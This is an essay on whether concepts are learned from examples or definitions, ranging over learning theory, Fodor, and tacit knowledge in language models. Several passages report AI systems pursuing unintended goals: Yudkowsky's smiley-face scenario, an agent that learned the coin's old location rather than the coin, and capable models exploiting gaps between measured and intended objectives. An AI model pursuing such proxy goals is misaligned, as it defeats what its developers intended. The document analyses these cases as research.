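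Unnatural inputs can later become natural. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay on AI, imagines a machine that has learned to tell living people from dead ones in pictures from ancient Greece. It could not use those examples to decide whether switching off a modern patient's life support is murder. No ancient Greek was kept breathing by a machine after severe brain damage, so none of the examples could depend on the considerations that such a case raises. A thought experiment about such a patient would have been far-fetched in 400 BC, but doctors now have to decide these cases.

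### When the source changes

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it later receives. Its effect depends on how much more common the badly handled cases become. If no kind of case becomes more than five times as common, a rule with an error of 1 per cent cannot end up with an error above 5 per cent. But if the second robot, with its rule that elephants are grey, moves from a place where one animal in a thousand is a red elephant to a place where half of them are, its error rises from 0.1 to 50 per cent. If a kind of case never occurred during training, no such calculation can put an upper limit on the error.

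Yudkowsky illustrates this with a well-known story about the US Army, which he says may not be true. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. They keep back another 100 photographs for testing, and the network classifies every one correctly. In the Army's tests, however, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

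The test gave the researchers good evidence that the network would nearly always be right about photographs from the same source, and it would have been. A rule that is wrong about more than 5 per cent of such photographs has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting all 100 right in a random sample. But the test could not show which difference between the photographs the network was using.

Yudkowsky applies this to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001, Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build these recognizers into more intelligent machines, which would treat human happiness as a reward. Yudkowsky objected that a sufficiently powerful machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build such a machine,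 recognizers would be more accurate than people and would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he accuses Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than about truth.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay in reply. Suppose the training data contains smiles, frowns, cats and boats, with only the smiles marked as positive. A rule that rejects molecular smiley faces fits this data, and so does a rule that accepts them, so the machine's bias will decide which one it learns. People find it obvious that the tiny faces don't count, and Yudkowsky thinks this is because they know what they want the machine to do. If they had a different purpose, such as sorting paintings, they would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. He calls a category "magical" if people expect a simple word such as "smile" to convey all these unstated purposes.

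He supports this with a count. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort such images into two groups. The count shows that a learner needs a bias, but not that its bias will differ from ours. The robot in Valiant's example also faces an astronomical number of possible labellings, and it finds a good rule because it considers only conjunctions. Critics of the essay point out that neural networks generalize much better than the count might suggest. They add that a present-day language model will answer no if asked whether molecular smiley faces are what anyone had in mind.

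Yudkowsky's defenders answer that a machine can classify the case correctly when someone asks about it and still pursue something else. Yudkowsky had made a similar point himself, writing that even if Hibbard's machine learned exactly which faces people call smiling, it could produce smiles by force. That would be a failure to choose the right concept, since the machine would have learned "smile" correctly.

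A machine that acts on a learned rule affects which cases the rule is applied to. Suppose its recognizer wrongly accepts one kind of object in a billion. This hardly matters when the recognizer is applied to photographs that people happen to take. But if the machine is built to produce the cheapest object its recognizer accepts, and the wrongly accepted one is the cheapest, it will produce that one every time. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes the general point that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between what developers measure and what they want. An error that is negligible in a weak system may therefore be serious in a stronger one that uses the same rule.

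### Learning without a fixed source

Some learners have guarantees that hold even when the old and new cases come from different sources. In *online learning*, cases arrive one at a time. The learner answers, finds out the right answer, and may then change its rule. Nothing needs to be random, and an adversary may choose the cases.

Under these conditions, the second robot makes at most 21 mistakes when there are 20 features and some conjunction is always right, because it can correct its rule at most 21 times. This limit holds whatever animals it meets and in whatever order. When no rule is perfect, for some classes of rules a learner can still keep its mistakes over *T* cases within about k√T of the best rule's total, where *k* depends on the class. The permitted excess grows only tenfold when the number of cases grows a hundredfold, so it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the cases.

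By this standard, grue is almost harmless. A learner choosing only between "green" and "grue" will make at most one mistake about emeralds, in January 2030, and will then know which hypothesis was right.

But the guarantee limits only the number of mistakes, not when they happen. The robot might sort thousands of grey elephants correctly and make its one remaining mistake about a red elephant that is charging at it. The guarantee also holds only if the learner survives its mistakes and finds out about them, which is reasonable to assume for a spam filter but not for a decision that nobody can reverse.

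In *active learning*, the learner tries to find its mistakes before they matter by asking a teacher about cases on which the remaining rules disagree. If each answer eliminates half the rules, 20 questions are enough to choose among a million. After seeing a single elephant, the second robot could describe the same animal with one feature changed, ask whether it would still be an elephant, and repeat this for each of the 20 features. The answers would give it the exact rule, and it would drop "grey" without seeing a red elephant.

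This works because each question tests a condition that affects many objects. Now suppose the robot considers one plain rule and also every version of it that reverses the answer for just one of the 1,048,576 possible animals. If the plain rule is right, a question about one animal eliminates only the version that reverses the answer for that animal, because all the others give the same answer as the plain rule. The robot would have to ask about every possible animal to be sure that the plain rule is right.

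If questions could always halve this class, 21 would be enough. Learning from random examples is also much less demanding, because by the finite-class bound only 370 are needed to reach an error of 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. A PAC learner doesn't need to eliminate a rival that is wrong about one rare animal, but an active learner must do so to be certain.

Such a class can arise without anyone designing it, because any class that contains all computer programs up to some generous length will contain many programs along with versions of them that make one exception. A learner could prefer the plain program because it is shorter, but then it would be relying on its bias again and not on the teacher's answers. It also couldn't avoid mistakes by asking the teacher whenever the surviving rules disagree. For each animal it has not yet asked about, some surviving rule makes an exception,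 so it would never stop asking.

### Agents that learn a different goal

Researchers have produced this kind of ambiguity in trained systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent learned to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. "Get the coin" and "go to that place" had earned the same rewards in every training level, so nobody could tell from the agent's success there which one it had learned. Adding more levels of the same kind would not have helped, because someone had to think of moving the coin to tell the two goals apart.

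The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training environments do not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new environments. The result gives no estimate of how often this will happen.

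A learner's bias affects how it extends its examples to new cases, and researchers can study that bias. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out to predict an agent's choices from its training history. The experimenters trained some agents to pursue one kind of object, and others to pursue one kind and then another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects and measured how often it chose each one. A steady preference in this test reveals something about how the agent extends its training that its success during training could not. If such preferences are predictable, developers will have some warning of which goal an agent is likely to pursue, although the sceptic will still be right that the examples did not fix that goal.

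*Alignment via Generalization* proposes that developers describe the intended behaviour with a family of measures, each with its own data, way of scoring errors and limit on how many are acceptable. They would train the system on some of these measures and test it on others, much as they already test systems on held-out examples. In the story of the tanks, they would hold back photographs from a different season or photographer, not just more photographs from the same days. A system that had learned to recognize cloudy weather would probably fail. The developers would still have to choose which measures to hold back, and a system could pass them all and fail in a situation nobody had thought to include.

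## Whether a trained learner holds a definition after all

In the story of the tanks, the network sorted photographs by the weather, although nobody had given it a rule about clouds. We can describe it as following the rule "cloudy means tank", or as having no rule, only many numbers that training had adjusted. People who put definitions first would prefer the first description, because if every trained learner has a rule, they can say that each learner had a definition all along, just one that is hard to read.

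### Inference without rules

The Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman and engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni argued over this with the philosopher Paul Thagard after publishing a short book on learning theory and induction. In *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, Thagard (2009) wrote that philosophers and psychologists had long recognized a kind of inference that goes from old cases to new ones "without intervening rules". One of his examples comes from Bertrand Russell, who thought we should infer that Socrates is mortal directly from the deaths of other men, without first concluding that all men are mortal. Russell preferred this because a conclusion about one man is more likely to be true than a conclusion about all men. Thagard's other examples include exemplar models and neural networks, whose connections are usually interpreted as encoding statistical patterns, not rules.

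Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, doubted that these examples lack rules. Once training has fixed a network's connections, the same input always produces the same answer, so the network defines a function from features to answers, and that function specifies a rule. The same is true of a simple exemplar model that gives each new item the label of the most similar remembered case.

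This argument is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) say that a yes/no classification rule can be identified with a set of points, one for each combination of features that gets a "yes". For "medium build", the rule is a region on the chart of height against weight. Anything that always gives the same answer to the same input has a rule in this sense, including a machine that looks up its answers in a table. Such a rule is much closer to an extension than to a definition. Thagard denied that the learner forms a general statement and then applies it, and a learner can have a rule in Harman and Kulkarni's sense without doing that.

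Another kind of learner has no fixed rule for single items. Harman and Kulkarni follow Vladimir Vapnik in using *transduction* to mean inference that takes into account which new cases have come up. The learner sees the new cases but not their labels, whereas an online learner is told the right answer after each guess.

Suppose a grocer knows only that a 100-gram apple is small and a 200-gram apple is large. She sorts each delivery by putting the boundary in the widest gap between neighbouring weights, including those of the two apples she already knows. On Monday the new apples weigh 140, 150, 160, 170, 180 and 190 grams. The widest gap is between 100 and 140, so she calls them all large. On Tuesday they weigh 110, 120, 130 and 140 grams. The widest gap is now between 140 and 200, so she calls them all small. She calls a 140-gram apple large on Monday and small on Tuesday, although her two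 labelled examples are the same.

No rule about an apple's weight could give both answers. The grocer does follow a short rule about whole deliveries, so transduction isn't free of rules. But an experimenter who expected one fixed boundary would think the grocer was being inconsistent. Harman and Kulkarni suggest that transduction may explain some findings that psychologists have interpreted as inconsistency or irrationality, and perhaps also one kind of moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. Thagard knew of no psychological theory of concept learning in which people use new cases this way, and no experiment showing that they can.

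### Rules that are short enough to survey

The rule that a classifier computes may have a short description even if the classifier contains nothing like that description. In the earlier example of Medin and Schaffer's theory, the learner had seen three cards that belonged to the category (a small red circle, a large red triangle and a large blue circle) and two that did not (a large and a small blue triangle). Suppose it now always gives the answer that the theory makes more probable. Of the eight possible cards, it accepts all except the two blue triangles, so its answers follow the rule "red or round".

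If the learner forgets the small red circle, the probability that it accepts a small red triangle falls from 63 to 46 per cent, as does the probability for a small blue circle, so it now rejects both. Its answers to the other six cards stay the same, and all eight answers now follow a different rule, "at least two of large, red and round". Both rules are short enough to be definitions, and each predicts the learner's answers perfectly for a while. But the learner never had either rule in any ordinary sense. It had some remembered cards and a way of comparing them, and its answers changed from one rule to the other because it forgot a card.

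A learner can also choose more deliberately which cases to store in place of a rule. In the example of medium build, the learner draws the smallest rectangle around all the men described to it as medium. It could discard its records of all but the lightest, heaviest, shortest and tallest of these men. The smallest rectangle around those four (or fewer, if one man is both the shortest and the lightest) is the same as before, so it still labels every man in the original sample correctly, even if there were thousands.

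In *sample compression*, a learner keeps a limited number of labelled examples, with a little extra information, and uses them to recover the right labels for the whole sample. In 2016, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved that this is possible for every class of finite VC dimension. The number of examples kept depends on the dimension and not on the size of the sample, although it may grow exponentially with the dimension.

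Compression blurs the contrast between remembering cases and having a rule. "At least as heavy as Tom, no heavier than Raj, at least as tall as Luis and no taller than Sam" names four remembered cases and is also a short definition of a rectangle. But for other classes, the instructions for deriving labels from the stored cases may be long and complicated, and anyone who wants to survey the rule has to survey those instructions too.

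### Rules that do something inside the learner

The cards suggest that a learner holds a definition only if something inside the learner corresponds to the definition and helps produce the learner's answers. The British philosopher Gareth Evans devised a test of this kind for the rules of language. Wright (1986) explains and criticizes the test in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*

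Evans set a high standard for belief. A rat that has been sick after eating something will avoid it. Although we may casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, Evans credited it only with a disposition, because all it can do is avoid the food. A person who believes the food is poisonous could also warn her family, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. Her belief can serve any number of projects, depending on what else she believes and wants. Evans thought that speakers' grasp of the rules that give sentences their meanings was like the rat's disposition, because speakers use those rules only to understand sentences.

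But he thought that dispositions could differ in their inner structure. Imagine a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald", which combine into 100 sentences. One theory lists what each sentence means. Another has 21 axioms, one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker's answers cannot show which of them describes her better.

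Evans held that she tacitly knows the theory with 21 axioms if she has a separate inner state for each of the 20 words. Two of these states would help explain her understanding of any given sentence, and each state would be involved in ten sentences. How she learns and forgets could provide evidence for this. If she understands new sentences as soon as she knows the words in them, and if an injury that stops her from understanding one sentence tends to stop her from understanding all the others that share one of its words, she probably doesn't have a separate ability for each of the 100 sentences.

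Wright agrees that such evidence would be significant, but doubts that it favours the axioms. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single physical state is involved in all ten sentences containing a certain name. That would describe the causes just as well without attributing any theory to the speaker. He also points out that Evans finds only 20 states for 21 axioms. The axiom without a state is the one for putting words together, which is the only general rule in the theory.

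A test based on inner causes may also be too easy to pass. A crane in flight adjusts the angle and spread of its wings much as it would if it understood aerodynamics. If having a mechanism whose effects fit a theory is enough for knowing the theory, the crane knows aerodynamics. Evans's test is somewhat stricter. The laws of lift describe the air around the wings, and they apply equally to a paper dart. To credit the crane with a rule, we would have to find a state inside it that is responsible for a whole range of adjustments, perhaps one that makes it spread its wings whenever its airspeed drops. Finding one would be a reason to say that the crane follows a rule about when to spread its wings, but not that it has a theory of why this works. Whether to call even this much "knowledge" is still open, and Evans's remarks about the rat suggest that he would not have called it belief.

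### Tacit knowledge in language models

The philosopher Martin Davies adapted this approach to neural networks in 1990 and concluded that they could not have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that large language models can.

Budding first distinguishes following a rule from merely conforming to one. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform both to the rule that cats have pointed ears and to the rule that cats have slit pupils. Testing it on an animal with floppy ears and slit pupils could show which rule describes its answers better, but not what causes them. A program has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". Tacit knowledge falls between mere conformity and explicit knowledge. Nobody can simply read the rule off the network, but something in the network functions as the rule.

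Davies required three things for this:

- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Inputs that belong together in meaning, such as all the questions about where the Eiffel Tower is, produce their answers through a common cause inside the system.
- Those inputs share some physical property that brings the common cause into play.

He thought that neural networks fail the last of these conditions. A network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activity that differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property for the cause to respond to. Budding answers that the patterns only need to be close to one another, as they are in language models, which represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers.

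Her evidence for a common cause comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. The results pointed to certain middle layers. They then altered connections in those layers to give the model a false fact, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model usually gave the new answer to rephrased questions, while most of its answers about other things stayed the same. If it had memorized each sentence separately, changing its answer to one question should not have changed its answers to the rephrased versions.

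Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to rephrased questions, and some affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well as editing the parts that the restoration method had picked out, so that method may not reliably find where a fact is stored. Budding's 2025 dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, examines two such methods and still describes the evidence as preliminary.

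The experiment is also about individual facts. To show that a model holds a definition of "chair", researchers would need to find a common cause of its verdicts on chairs in general. Even that cause might not be a definition. Budding follows Davies in not requiring that anyone can say what the inner cause means, and she allows that some structures might guide a network's behaviour although nobody could describe them in meaningful terms even in principle. If such a structure caused a network's verdicts on chairs, the network would have tacit knowledge of chairs but nothing we could call a definition of them.

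Other researchers use "tacit knowledge" for something language models may have no access to. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne discuss physicists who decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves, largely because of what they had picked up in conversation within a closed group of experts. Collins and Thorne argue that language models cannot take part in such conversations, or at least do not at present. This doesn't conflict with Budding's argument, which is about how a model stores what it has learned, whatever the source.

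A trained system can also hold a short rule that causes its answers but is wrong. Budding describes an image classifier that recognized horses by a watermark, which appeared on all the photographs of horses in its training set. The rule "has this watermark" is short, but it does not define a horse. *Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's review of Harman and Kulkarni's book, makes the more general point that a rule can predict well without being true. A learner that knows the general form of the true rule but has too few examples to work out its details may even predict better with a simpler rule that it knows to be false.

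### Rules that the learner can state

Socrates would have asked the learner for its definition. Valiant's second robot could answer him, since it can print "has a trunk and has four legs". Someone who can recite the definition of a grandmother but identifies grandmothers by grey hair and glasses could answer too, so stating a correct definition doesn't show that the speaker uses it to classify things. An English speaker who notices how she forms plurals may also discover the rule the linguists found, but her plurals were correct before that and she will probably go on forming them the same way.

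Evans's example of the poison suggests why it matters whether a learner can put a definition into words, even if it sorts perfectly well without doing so. Wright points out that speakers who know the axioms explicitly can express that knowledge in many ways, including by lying, agreeing, keeping quiet and sarcastically denying it. Similarly, a tax official who can state the rule for a deduction can use it to decide claims, advise a client, draft a form or argue that the rule is unfair. If the rule only produces her verdicts, it is more like the rat's aversion in Evans's example.

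A learner therefore most clearly holds a definition when it can state a short rule and its verdicts depend on that rule. The second robot meets this standard, as does a clerk who works through a checklist. Most people do not seem to grasp "chair" this way, and experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's stated rules match its verdicts.

### When sorting is easier to learn than the definition

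Some concepts have a short definition that a learner cannot feasibly find from examples, even though it can feasibly learn to classify things by those concepts. Pitt and Valiant proved this in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), under a standard assumption about the limits of computers.

Suppose a museum gives a discount to anyone who is a student and under 26, or who is retired and a local resident. This definition has two alternatives, each with two conditions. Writing *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the conditions, it has the form "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*)". We can get an equivalent definition by taking one condition from each alternative in every possible way:

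- student or retired
- student or local resident
- under 26 or retired
- under 26 or local resident

Visitors get the discount if and only if they satisfy all four lines, but a visitor who read the list might not notice that the discount is meant for two groups. With three alternatives of five conditions each, the list would have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 lines, and with ten alternatives it would have nearly ten million.

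Valiant's striking-out method can learn the list. For three alternatives and 20 features, it starts with 9,920 possible lines of up to three items. The work grows with the number of features, but at a manageable rate if the number of alternatives stays small.

Pitt and Valiant show, however, that for any fixed number of alternatives from two upwards, no learner can quickly learn the definition in its original form for every concept and every distribution unless RP = NP. That would mean that programs using random choices could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

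The proof turns a known hard problem into a learning problem. In the hard problem, a host must seat guests at two tables so that no group on a given list sits entirely at one table. Suppose the guests are Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dev, and the groups are Ann and Ben, and Ben, Cleo and Dev. We give the guests one feature each, called *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The four positive examples are objects that lack exactly one feature, a different one each. The two negative examples are an object that lacks only *a* and *b* and an object that lacks only *b*, *c* and *d*.

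If Ann and Cleo sit at one table and Ben and Dev at the other, the rule "(*b* and *d*) or (*a* and *c*)" fits all six examples. Each table has an alternative in the rule, which lists the features of the guests who are not sitting there. An object that lacks only Ann's feature meets the alternative for Ann's table. The rule would accept an object that lacks the features of a whole group only if the whole group sat at one table, which the seating prevents. Pitt and Valiant also prove the converse, that any rule with two alternatives that fits the examples provides a seating plan.

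We can make all the positive examples equally likely, make all the negative ones equally likely, and set the permitted error too low to allow even one mistake. A PAC learner that always produced rules with two alternatives would then have to find a seating plan whenever one existed. Finding a plan for four guests is easy, but nobody knows a quick method that works for every long list of guests and groups.

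Allowing slightly longer definitions doesn't help much. Concepts with four alternatives remain infeasible to learn even if the learner's definition may have five. But if the learner may use lists like the museum's, the problem becomes manageable, because the striking-out method doesn't require working out which conditions belong together. Pitt and Valiant remark that a change of representation can often make a difficult learning task easy.

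They prove a similar result for rules that count features, such as "an elephant has at least 5 of these 12 features". Learning these rules in their own form is also infeasible unless RP = NP. Yet earlier work had shown that learners can feasibly find rules that give each feature a weight and accept an object if the total is high enough. Every counting rule is also a weighted rule, with each weight set to one or zero. So a learner can learn to recognize a concept of the kind that prototype theory describes, but end up with uneven weights instead of the simple count that defines it.

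These results support the view that recognition is possible without a definition, since a learner can become reliable without finding the short definition. They also give the other side an argument for stating definitions, because a pupil who sees only examples may never recover the museum's rule in the one-sentence form that a teacher who knows it could give. Neither result shows that the task is hard for the examples people ordinarily meet. Pitt and Valiant's result depends on specially constructed distributions, and they say that learning may still be feasible for more natural ones.

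### Fodor's argument that learning is circular

All these learners must be able to represent rules before they see any examples. Jerry Fodor, who raised the pet-fish objection, thought that this requirement makes learning a concept impossible. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Cognitive Science Society, 2005) is the transcript of a symposium where he restated his argument.

In Fodor's 1975 version of the argument, learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it. Learners need concepts to form a hypothesis, so they cannot learn their simplest concepts this way. Fodor also held that most everyday concepts are simple, because they have no definitions that break them into parts. He concluded that most concepts are not learned. Critics mainly attacked his claim that most concepts are simple, and by 2005 he thought his argument did not need it.

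The new version applies even to "bachelor". To learn that a bachelor is an unmarried man, the learner has to consider the hypothesis that "bachelor" expresses the property of being an unmarried man. But in Fodor's view, anyone who can think about that property already has the concept, whatever word they use for it. So "you can't learn a concept you don't already have". Fodor thought people might still acquire concepts in some way other than learning, as a gosling acquires its attachment to the first moving thing it sees, so he did not infer that all concepts are innate.

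Being able to express a rule is different from having considered it. Valiant's second robot could express the rule "has a trunk and has four legs" before it heard anyone call out "elephant", which seems to support Fodor. But the robot first arrives at that rule when it makes its last correction, and it didn't need to consider the rule beforehand because the elephants determined its corrections. Fodor could answer that this is acquisition without hypothesis testing and so not learning in his sense, but then he and Valiant disagree mainly about the word "learning". His argument is harder to avoid for "trunk" and "legs", which the robot must have had from the start or got in some other way.

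Fodor blamed the popularity of concept learning on the idea that having a concept is being able to sort things. He thought sorting depends on already having the concept. People sort dogs from other animals by thinking about which ones are dogs, so sorting is only one sign that they have the concept. He added that we can think about things without being able to sort them, but that we must be able to think about things in order to sort them. The first claim is plausible, since most people can wonder about elm trees without being able to tell them from beeches. A supporter of recognition would deny the second. The horse network sorted photographs by their watermarks, but few people would say that it was thinking about watermarks.

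At the same symposium, the developmental psychologist Jean Mandler rejected the claim that concepts are always learned by testing hypotheses, arguing that a newborn has no concepts with which to form one. She proposed that babies redescribe what they see using about 16 inborn spatial notions, such as "up", "container" and "contact". On her account, a baby first understands an animal as something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. Mandler therefore agrees with Fodor that something must be inborn for learning to begin, but she thinks it is a small set of notions from which babies build early concepts that do have definitions.

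She also distinguishes these concepts from the perceptual habits that let a baby recognize something as familiar. As an example, she recalls that she had looked at faces all her life but was over 50 when she noticed that people's eyes are level with their ears. She had thought the eyes were higher.

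## Concepts that cannot feasibly be learned from examples alone

Pitt and Valiant's museum discount was hard to learn in its original form but manageable as a longer list. For some other concepts, no change of form helps, because a learner that could sort examples by them, using any form of rule, could also break codes that nobody knows how to break. Some of these concepts have one-line definitions, so they are a good test of whether examples can always replace a definition.

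As with short definitions in general, the obstacle is the amount of computation, not a shortage of examples. Suppose a learner knows everything about a cipher except its key, which has 128 binary digits. By the finite-class bound, 1,867 examples are enough for an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. But a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to test every key against those examples.

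### The cipher argument

Trying every key is a clumsy method, and there might be a quicker one. Valiant used the following argument to suggest that for some concepts there is none:

1. Anyone who has the key can encode a message quickly. Each digit of the encoded message gives us a concept, namely the messages for which that digit comes out as 1.
2. Spies sometimes obtain messages together with their encoded forms, and may even trick the sender into encoding messages of their choice. A good cipher has to withstand this. Even with many such pairs, a spy must have no feasible way to find a program that encodes new messages, or one that comes close.
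3. These pairs are labelled examples, and the messages that the spy chose are questions to a teacher. A spy who could learn the concept for every digit would have the forbidden program.
4. So if the cipher is good, at least one of these concepts is easy to apply with the key but not feasible to learn without it.

Servedio describes a stronger version, based on work by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who studied families of functions that have short keys but whose answers no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose we had a learner for such a family. We could let it study some answers and then check its rule on new inputs. If the answers came from coin tosses, the rule would be right about half the time, because old tosses don't help predict new ones. If the rule did much better, we would know that the answers came from a function with a key. The learner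 would therefore give us the test that was supposed to be impossible. This argument works even if all inputs are equally likely and the learner can choose which ones to ask about.

### A concept with a one-line definition

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) uses ciphers that let anyone encode a message but only the owner of a secret decode it. Alice publishes her encoding instructions, Bob uses them to write to her, and Eve eavesdrops. Eve can make her own examples for learning to decode by encoding any message she likes, because she then knows what the result should decode to.

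RSA, a widely used cipher of this kind, works with remainders. In a toy version, Alice picks the prime numbers 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55. To encode a number such as 7, Bob cubes it to get 343, divides by 55, and sends the remainder, 13. To decode 13, Alice raises it to the 27th power, an exponent she worked out from her two primes, and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7.

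Now take the concept "code for an odd number". Eve can find out that 13 and 14 fall under it, because they encode 7 and 9, and that 17 does not, because it encodes 8. The concept has a short definition: a number falls under it if its 27th power leaves an odd remainder when divided by 55.

Eve can easily split 55 into 5 and 11 and work out the 27, but nobody knows a feasible way to do this when Alice's primes have several hundred digits each. Kearns and Valiant also rely on an earlier proof that anyone who can tell codes for odd numbers from codes for even ones slightly better than by chance can use that ability to decode whole messages. So if RSA is secure, Eve cannot feasibly learn to tell the two kinds of code apart noticeably better than by guessing. This holds whatever form her rule takes, as long as she can apply it in a reasonable time.

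Kearns and Valiant showed that simpler concepts can be this hard to learn too. Raising a number to a huge power takes a lot of arithmetic, so they moved most of it into the examples. Instead of 13 alone, an example lists the remainders of 13 and its 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th powers, which are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. Since 27 is 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, Alice only has to multiply 13, 4, 36 and 31 and take the remainder, which is again 7. The longer list does not help Eve, because she could have calculated it herself. But a fairly small formula made of "and", "or" and "not" can do the rest of the decoding, so no feasible learner can learn every formula of that size. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, and for a simplified kind of neural network with a fixed number of layers.

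These results assume that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved. A feasible learner for these formulas could decode RSA, factor certain products of two primes, and recognize which numbers are remainders of squares, so the results hold if any one of these problems is hard. A large enough quantum computer could solve all three, but other researchers have derived similar results from problems about lattices, for which nobody knows a quick quantum method. Servedio explains that some unproved assumption is necessary for now, because if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, they could also quickly find a rule to fit any set of examples, and nobody has ruled this out.

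### The unsettled cases

Conjunctions are easy to learn, but formulas in general appear not to be. Several kinds of rule fall between the two in complexity, and whether they are easy to learn was still unsettled as of Servedio's 2025 survey.

Rules like the museum's, which join alternatives with "or", can feasibly be learned if there are only a few alternatives. If the number of alternatives can grow with the number of features, the fastest known method takes time that grows exponentially with roughly the cube root of the number of features. Several researchers have proved that no feasible method exists if certain random logic puzzles are hard to prove unsolvable. Servedio reports that the current assumptions of this kind have survived considerable scrutiny, but the first such result, in 2014, used a stronger assumption that soon turned out to be false.

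Another open case is a rule that depends on only a few features out of many. Suppose 5 features out of 1,000 matter. There are about 8 trillion sets of five, and if the examples can come from any source, no known method is much faster than trying them all. A learner that can ask questions has a much easier task. It takes two objects that get different answers, changes one to match the other on half of the features where they differ, and asks about the result. From the answer, it can identify a half that must contain a feature that matters. Repeating this step on that half finds one such feature in at most ten questions.

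### What a definition can do that examples cannot

Someone who knows the definition of Alice's concept can start sorting numbers immediately. If RSA is secure, someone who has only examples cannot feasibly do much better than guess. So examples cannot replace a definition for every concept, although Wittgenstein may be right that they are not a poor substitute for a definition of "game".

Eve fails because she cannot feasibly find a key that fits the examples. The sceptic's problem, that too many different rules fit the examples, is not the obstacle here, because with enough examples almost any key that fits them would serve her well.

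This argument only partly supports people who put definitions first. It shows that Bob can't feasibly learn to sort the numbers from examples alone, but it doesn't show that he needs the definition to sort them. If Alice gave him a sealed machine that decodes the numbers, he could sort them perfectly without knowing the definition.

### Teaching the parts first

Valiant concluded that if learners can get only fairly simple concepts from examples, a teacher has to build complicated concepts out of simple ones, choosing, naming and ordering the intermediate concepts much as a programmer would. We could then use the theory to find the "maximum granularity", or largest size, of the concepts a learner can acquire from examples without programming. He expected that above some level of difficulty, people would have to program part of a skill explicitly.

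Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, turned this idea into a method that provably works for any rule a circuit of manageable size can compute. Their example is a simplified version of the American tax authority's definition of a taxpayer's "dependent", which they split into seven lessons:

| Lesson | What the learner has to recognize |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gets more than half their support from me, and has not filed a joint tax return |
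| 2 | Is my child or my parent |
| 3 | Is under 19 or in college |
| 4 | Has an income below $1,900 and meets lesson 2 |
| 5 | Is my child and meets lesson 3 |
| 6 | Meets lesson 4 or lesson 5 |
| 7 | Meets lesson 1 and lesson 6, and so is my dependent |

In each lesson, the teacher shows the learner random people and says only whether each one fits that lesson's concept. The learner knows that the rule joins two items with "and" or "or", and that each item is a basic feature, an earlier concept, or the opposite of one of these. That leaves at most 650 possible rules in the last lesson and 2,772 in all seven lessons together. A learner that had to find all seven rules at once would have over 800 million billion combinations to consider, because the numbers for the separate lessons multiply instead of adding up. This example would be manageable anyway, since seven yes/no features distinguish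 only 128 kinds of people, but the gap between the two totals grows with every extra rule.

In lesson 5, the teacher does not repeat which people meet the definition from lesson 3, so the learner has to rely on what it learned earlier, which may be wrong. Rivest and Sloan solve this by having the learner keep every rule that fits a lesson's examples instead of choosing one. Suppose all the adult students in lesson 3 had incomes below $1,900 and all the other adults earned more. Then "under 19 or in college" and "under 19 or has an income below $1,900" both fit, and the learner keeps both. The correct rule is always among those kept, so if they all give the same result for a person, that result must be right. The learner uses only such people as examples in later lessons.

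After the last lesson, the learner answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". It answers "I don't know" about an adult student who earns $5,000 because its rules for lesson 3 give different answers for this case. It can then ask the teacher for more examples of that lesson. With high probability, it will seldom answer "I don't know", and its "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. By contrast, the robot that had seen only grey elephants rejected red ones without any sign of doubt.

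The teacher never has to state a rule, but must know which concepts to teach and in what order. Someone who could only recognize dependents could not plan these lessons. The method is therefore a compromise between giving examples and giving a definition. Alice could use it to teach someone to decode her messages, but it doesn't help Eve, because she has no such teacher.

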